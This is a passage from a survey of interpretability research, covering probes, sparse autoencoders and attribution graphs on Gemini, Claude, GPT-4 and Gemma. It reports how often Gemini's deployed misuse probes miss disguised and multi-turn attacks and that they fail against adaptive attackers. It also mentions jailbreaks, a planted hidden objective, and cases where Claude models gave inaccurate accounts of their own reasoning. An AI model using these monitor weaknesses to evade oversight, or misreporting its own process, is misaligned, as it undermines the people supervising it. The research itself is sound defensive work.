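The main obstacle was prompt length. The team trained on short prompts, but a user can hide a request in a whole code repository, and the long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 50 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is −0.9997 and the probe misses the attack.

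Taking the highest score instead finds the attack but multiplies false alarms, because a long harmless text has many chances to contain one odd token. The design the team selected slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. With equal weights, a window inside the attack scores 5, while a window with one stray token at 5 and nine tokens at −1 scores −0.4.

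| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

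The weighted error covers all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its error to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best was as accurate as the hand-made one.

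The probe and the language model work well together. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

These findings shaped probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The probes are a filter and cannot be the whole defence. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of disguised ones, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

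### Steering against prompting

Asking a model for what one wants is simpler than steering it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *AxBench*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They generated 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts per layer. A language model then gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

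| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was easily the best steering method. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the user's instruction. The linear probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering, which fits the worry that probes may pick up correlates of a concept. Word counts detected concepts almost as well as the probe did, so many of these concepts could be identified from the words in the text alone.

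Later work has improved the methods more than it has changed their ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark when they used supervision to choose and label the features. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the 2025 tests, well below prompting.

Steering is still useful where prompting works better. Users can sometimes get a model to ignore its prompt, but they can't remove a vector that the developer adds to the activations. Steering also serves as an experiment. Zou and colleagues point out that a direction that can both read and control a behaviour deserves more trust than one that can only read it, because control is causal evidence.

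### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, Llama 2 up to 70 billion | 3 months | about 8 | one direction per concept | under a hundred-millionth, by a rough estimate | basis for later probes |
| Apollo Research, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 months | about 10 | one property | negligible | template for later detectors |
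| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 7 months | unknown; size undisclosed | one kind of misuse | not reported | filter in a public product |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion | under a year | about 7 | false statements | not reported | public dataset |

The gap for Llama 2 again uses PaLM for comparison. The later gaps use mixture-of-experts models, with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) for Apollo and Kimi K3 for Hollinsworth and colleagues. The compute estimate for Llama 2 assumes 128 pairs of 100-token examples, or about 26,000 tokens, compared with the 2 trillion tokens used in training.

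These lags are all much shorter than the six years for InceptionV1 or the nearly four for GPT-2 small. Researchers' effort goes into preparing examples, and the amount of effort depends more on the concept than on the model. Cybersecurity experts labelled attack prompts for the Gemini probes, and von Klinski and colleagues checked the questions behind 8,916 responses by hand.

This work yields a coarse explanation. The Gemini probe indicates that a prompt resembles an attack, but not how Gemini recognises attacks or what the model would do next. The more accurate probes are also harder to interpret. A linear probe is a single direction that a researcher can add to the residual stream to test its effect, while the most powerful probe in *Telling FIBS* is itself a small transformer.

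## Dictionary features, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A probe can find only concepts that someone chose in advance. Listing a model's concepts without choosing them first requires a unit to count, and neurons are a poor unit because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic trained, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Between October 2023 and June 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI instead used features learned by a second network, applying this method first to a one-layer model and later to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

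### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, though some researchers challenged it in 2026. A network that has more features to represent than it has neurons can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a network small enough to draw in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

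"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The result depended on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

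Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. After the same correction, only feature 2 remains, although it is absent from the input.

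Such collisions become less common as features become sparser. At 90% sparsity, a feature that is present appears alone in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. At 50% sparsity, the figure is 6%. Larger networks also have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, but thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

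Superposition makes neurons polysemantic because many overlapping directions share each neuron, but there is at least one other cause. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to train models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They explained this with a network that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The team stopped trying to train models without polysemantic neurons and worked on separating the features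 in existing models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry i has a direction dᵢ and an activation

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ are learned. The reconstruction adds up the active entries:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

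The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training uses no labels, so people or language models work out afterwards what each entry means by reading the texts that activate it.

Suppose a model has a stream of two numbers, with "French" along (1, 0) and "food" along (0, 1). A dictionary with three entries might learn the following:

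| Entry | Activation for the stream (x, y) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, x − y) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | max(0, y − 1.5x) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | max(0, x + y − 2) | (0.6, 0.8) |

A French word with the stream (2, 0) activates only entry 1, and a food word with (0, 2) activates only entry 2. A word for a French cheese, with (3, 4), activates only entry 3, at a strength of 5. This reconstructs the stream exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5. Using 3 units of French and 4 of food would also be exact, but the loss would be 0.7, so training favors the single entry.

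The example also shows two known defects. The first is shrinkage, in which the penalty makes activations systematically too small. Here the loss falls slightly further, to 0.4975, if entry 3 outputs 4.95 instead of 5. The second is feature absorption. Entry 1 looks like a detector for French, but it does not activate on a French cheese because entry 3 covers that case instead. The loss favors short descriptions, whether or not the network itself represents French food as one concept.

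### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer that had 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. The largest autoencoder used about 134 million weights to describe the 512 neurons. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them.

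The team argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features together explained a non-trivial part of what the neurons did. Separately, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had just reported similar work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Neither result showed that the method would work on a model in practical use.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model, released 11 weeks earlier. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

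The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet claimed to be the bridge. Another activated on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising it made Sonnet predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

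These experiments are good evidence for the features the team picked, but the evidence for typical features is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict new activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found the neurons much less interpretable. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3, so most features did not simply correspond to single neurons.

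In a separate test of specificity, Claude 3 Opus scored how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. Sensitivity, meaning whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, was harder to measure, and the team could offer only basic checks. For example, the bridge feature fired on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in several languages.

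### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on activations over 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They replaced the penalty on activations with TopK, a simpler rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. This removes shrinkage, because no penalty pushes the remaining activations down.

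They also reduced the number of dead features, which both teams defined as features inactive over 10 million tokens. In the team's tests, up to 90% of a dictionary's features could be dead without countermeasures. To keep features active, they started each feature's encoder weights parallel to its direction and added a training term that makes dead features reconstruct what the live ones miss.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features | Reconstruction |
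|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.0 million | 2% | about 1 million | at least 65% of variance |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | at least 65% of variance |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | at least 65% of variance |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million | loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

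OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live features. The researchers found features for concepts as technical as algebraic rings, but conceded that a large share of the features' random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They also warned that an imprecise explanation of a feature can score well. In earlier work, the explanation "the word stop" got a high score for a neuron-like unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

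The last column uses two different measures, and the one for GPT-4 is more informative. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstructed ones, it predicted text as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the reconstruction error set GPT-4 back by about 17 months of compute growth.

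An older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, gives the same autoencoder a score of 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Circuit faithfulness scores have the same weakness.

### Scaling laws for autoencoders

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a network's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. Both teams fitted them using small training runs to plan larger ones. Templeton and colleagues found that training loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and that the best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps.

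Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained in GPT-4 by a dictionary with n features, of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first part shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, a dictionary of 131,000 leaves 42% of the variance unexplained (0.22 + 0.20), and one of 16 million leaves 30% (0.10 + 0.20). By this formula, no dictionary would explain more than about 80% at that sparsity. The researchers had not expected this limit. They suspect that activations contain some components with little or no structure, which a dictionary can't compress.

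They also trained autoencoders with the same k on a series of models built like GPT-4. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This makes it harder for the method to keep up with larger models, whereas a linear probe only needs to grow with the width of the residual stream.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

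Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough and many streets within them. Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary for a feature for each borough and found one for only about 60%. For each concept, they took the five features that activated most strongly, had a model describe them, and asked a person to judge whether any description specifically covered the concept.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how common it was in text. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. The pattern was similar for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

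A reconstruction can preserve a concept even when the dictionary has no single feature for it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, but a researcher who searched the dictionary for a New York City feature would not find one. This matters because the method is meant to let researchers read individual features. Larger dictionaries also add new concepts and divide existing ones more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake features appears only in the two larger ones. It is therefore hard to define a complete list of features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of its length, but thought they were probably orders of magnitude short.

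### The cost of a complete dictionary

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of tokens. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. If it is 10,000, the 16-million-feature dictionary has about 3.2 × 10¹¹ weights. At six operations per weight per token, training on 40 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, or 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. This excludes the compute used to run GPT-4 to produce the activations, and it ignores OpenAI's software for skipping zeros, which in theory reduces the operations by up to a factor of six.

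A billion live features would be about 67 times as many as that dictionary has. Templeton and colleagues expect the data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, so compute would grow with the square of that number, about 4,500-fold, to some 17 times what was used to train GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows more slowly, as the 0.65 power of dictionary size, which would lower the total to about 4 times GPT-4's training compute. They expect this slower growth to end at some point, since there would eventually be too little data for each feature. Even with the full sixfold reduction, a dictionary for one layer would take 0.6 to 3 times GPT-4's training compute.

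This rough calculation matches the Anthropic team's judgement that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model. The team wrote that the field needed far more efficient algorithms, and suggested autoencoders built as mixtures of experts, or ones that learn rare features from less data.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a practical task on which autoencoders would beat simpler methods. They chose detecting harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results in a March 2025 post.

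They expected autoencoders to have an advantage when the test data differed from the training data. A linear probe can use every number in the residual stream, so it may pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The training set's 4,046 prompts included harmless requests and harmful ones, some of the latter wrapped in four kinds of jailbreak. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. A further 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

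| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | could not fit the training set | much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | good | distinctly worse |
| Linear probe on the reconstructed activations | – | significantly worse |

The published autoencoders had not been trained on real conversations, so the team also fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. A probe that could use the entire reconstruction also did worse than the linear probe (last row of the table), so the restriction to a few features was only part of the problem. The autoencoder had discarded some of the information that marks a request as harmful.

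The result could mean that Gemma does not represent harmful intent as a single concept and the linear probe works by combining many, or that the concept exists but the autoencoder failed to learn it. In either case, the team considered the result evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool. It decided to give fundamental research on them lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

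The team acknowledged that the test was slightly biased against the autoencoders. Autoencoder features had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which might have misled the linear probe, before the comparison.

### Other tests against simple baselines

This evidence comes from one task on one model, but other groups reached similar results. In the AxBench comparison, autoencoder features were much worse than linear probes at detecting concepts. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under difficult conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also matched them at finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data.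 In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same group reported that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from a known set of features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to untangle than a language model's activations, but the result shows that the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is, on its own, weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

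### The case for discovery

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected in the comments on the DeepMind post that the test did not measure how well autoencoders split up activations. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because the hypothesis under test, that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, could be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. Another commenter argued that a linear probe is the natural tool for someone who starts with a human definition of harm and clean examples, whereas an autoencoder might find the model's own, slightly different concept, which could be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

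These objections are fair, but they do not explain why the reconstruction lost information that the probe needed. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failures together, and that most of the good applications so far were in discovery, where a researcher does not know what to look for. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should lower their expectations. Marks saw most of the value in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate an unwanted behaviour, but a person could remove it by switching off the relevant features.

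Templeton and colleagues gave an example of discovery in 2024. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer. They noticed a feature for inner conflict among those active just before the reply. When they raised it to twice its normal maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A probe could have found the same direction, but only if somebody had thought to look for inner conflict. The team also built directions from the same handful of examples by subtracting average activations. These directions were uninterpretable and mostly failed to steer the model, though the researchers doubted that this proved dictionary features had a practical advantage.

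Even for discovery, autoencoders have alternatives. Marks's group ran an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective planted in a model, and found that ordinary semantic search of the training data was a good baseline. Autoencoders therefore seem most useful when researchers can't search the training data or don't know which examples to collect.

Anthropic was still using dictionary features in 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, called them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers there typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The post also reported two practical problems, which are that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature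 activations and that many of these concern syntax or particular words.

One remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. Kevin Der and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. In one test, the model said 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the one trained on averages had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

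| Test, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Turn-averaged | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the right turn from ten, given its features | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as a complete description of the turn | 77% | 23% |

The averaged features lose detail, including the exact words that make a turn easy to identify, but they give a person much less to read. The preference figures come from a language model's judgement, so they are weaker evidence than success on a task.

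The survey by Barez and colleagues lists further problems that affect any use of the method, including duplicate features and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random point. A feature that appears in one run and not in the next is still a useful lead but a poor basis for claiming that a model lacks some concept.

### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
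|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | none; trained for the study | thousands or more | part of one layer of 512 neurons | not reported | basis for the larger dictionaries |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks | unknown; size undisclosed | one layer; features for about 60% of London boroughs | not reported | steering experiments; method for later safety studies |
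| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 15 months | unknown; size undisclosed | one layer; loss equal to a model with 10% of the compute | about 0.4%, by a rough estimate | public code and training recipe |
| Smith and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 9 months | about 75 | one concept | not reported | change in the team's research priorities |

The gap for Gemma 2 is again relative to DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic and OpenAI could study their own production models because they had access to the activations, so the two undisclosed gaps were probably far smaller than those of the circuit studies. These two studies fell short in coverage, and both teams' evidence suggests that each further gain takes more resources than the last.

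## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary feature shows that a concept is active in one layer, but not what activated it or how it affects the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that linked features into step-by-step accounts of single predictions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model Anthropic had released five months earlier.

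### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at one point, so a researcher who wants to connect features in two layers still has to trace the connection through the neurons between them. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the neuron layer itself. In the toy model from the first section, the first layer receives (1, 2) and adds (1.5, −3) to the stream. An autoencoder would learn to reproduce (1, 2) from itself, while a transcoder would learn to produce (1.5, −3) from (1, 2), using only a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits, and Anthropic's method builds on that work.

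In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to that neuron layer's output and to every later one. Feature i has the activation

aᵢ = JumpReLU(wᵢ·x)

where x is the stream at the feature's layer, wᵢ is a learned list of weights, and JumpReLU keeps a value above a learned threshold and turns anything lower into zero. The prediction for the output of neuron layer m is

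ŷₘ = Σ aᵢdᵢ,ₘ

The sum runs over all features in layers up to m, and dᵢ,ₘ is the direction that feature i writes at layer m. Training minimises

Σₘ ‖yₘ − ŷₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where yₘ is the layer's true output, ‖dᵢ‖ is the combined length of the feature's directions, and λ and c are settings. The tanh function rises and then levels off at 1. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features and adds little for a strong activation.

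Letting features write to many layers makes the results easier to read, because models often repeat a concept from layer to layer. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in layer 1. The shorter account may be less accurate, since the model may well pass the concept along in stages.

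### The replacement model and its errors

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the neuron layers. For the 18-layer model, a replacement model built with a 10-million-feature transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

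A replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, attention weights and normalisation factors (the numbers it uses to rescale the stream).
2. At every token and layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction.
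3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The corrected model gives exactly the original's output. That match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it.

### Attribution and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

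Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up every route between the two through the residual stream and the attention heads.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25 to the same feature. Multiplying activation by weight gives contributions of 2 and 0.5. If an error term adds 0.3, the total input to the Texas feature is 2.8, and the Dallas feature accounts for 71% of it. Repeating the calculation for every active feature, and for the output token, gives the attribution graph. Its nodes are features, tokens, errors and outputs, and its edges are the contributions.

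The full graph is too large to read. A ten-token prompt with 235 active features per token has about 2,350 feature nodes and up to 2.8 million pairs of them. To decide what to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to one. They then measure a node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path to the output and adding up the paths. If "Austin" gets 30% of its input directly from Texas and 50% from a "say Austin" feature, which gets 60% of its own input from Texas, then the influence of Texas is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. With the shares in a matrix S, the calculation for all nodes at once is

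S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

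Finally, a researcher reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and manually groups features with similar roles. This step is subjective, and the researchers found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced their results with an unfinished sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could have memorised the link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

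The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. A weaker edge connects the Dallas features directly to the "say Austin" features.

To test the graph, the researchers set one group at a time to minus twice its normal activation in the real model. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give the resulting probabilities:

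| Group inhibited | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | no clear favourite; Austin 6% |
| State | Austin 91% |
| Capital | Texas 66% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76% |

Without the Dallas features, the model still names a capital but no longer represents the state. Without the capital-naming features, it still represents the state but doesn't name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

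That swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Effects on features inside the model are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when one feature feeds directly into another and attention stays fixed, inhibiting the first is nearly certain to lower the second. The experiments are therefore a real test only of effects further along and of the final output. They also required pushing features unnaturally far, past zero to negative activations, which suggests that the labelled features carry only part of the mechanism.

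### Rhyme planning and addition

Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until it had to choose the last word.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline before the rhyming line, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the choice of the word "like" earlier in the original line. In 25 other poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The team found planned-word features in only about half the poems it examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems,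 or the model does not always plan.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer and activates features for a sum near 92. Another handles only the last digits, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the account is incomplete even for a two-digit sum.

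The last-digit feature also worked outside arithmetic. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model used the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date to predict the publication year, 1995. Replacing the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A researcher looking only for an arithmetic circuit would probably not have tested citations.

Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1 when asked how it had done the sum. The graph showed no such step, which is a reason not to assume that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is accurate.

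### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, and even there the findings cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained researcher can identify the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, but testing takes additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

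Some of the failures occur because the graphs take attention weights as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction mechanism that Anthropic's researchers had worked out in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues described this as a kind of regression. The same problem occurred with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Later in 2025, a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, added attributions for attention, which let the team check some mechanisms it had only guessed at before.

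Error terms can also hide the computation, because they feed into other nodes but the graph doesn't show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request in scrambled capitals for password-stealing software, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. A safety investigator would most want to explain the model's behavior on unusual inputs like this.

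Attribution graphs also leave out suppressed features, because they show only active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names switch that default off. The team found the suppressed features only by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

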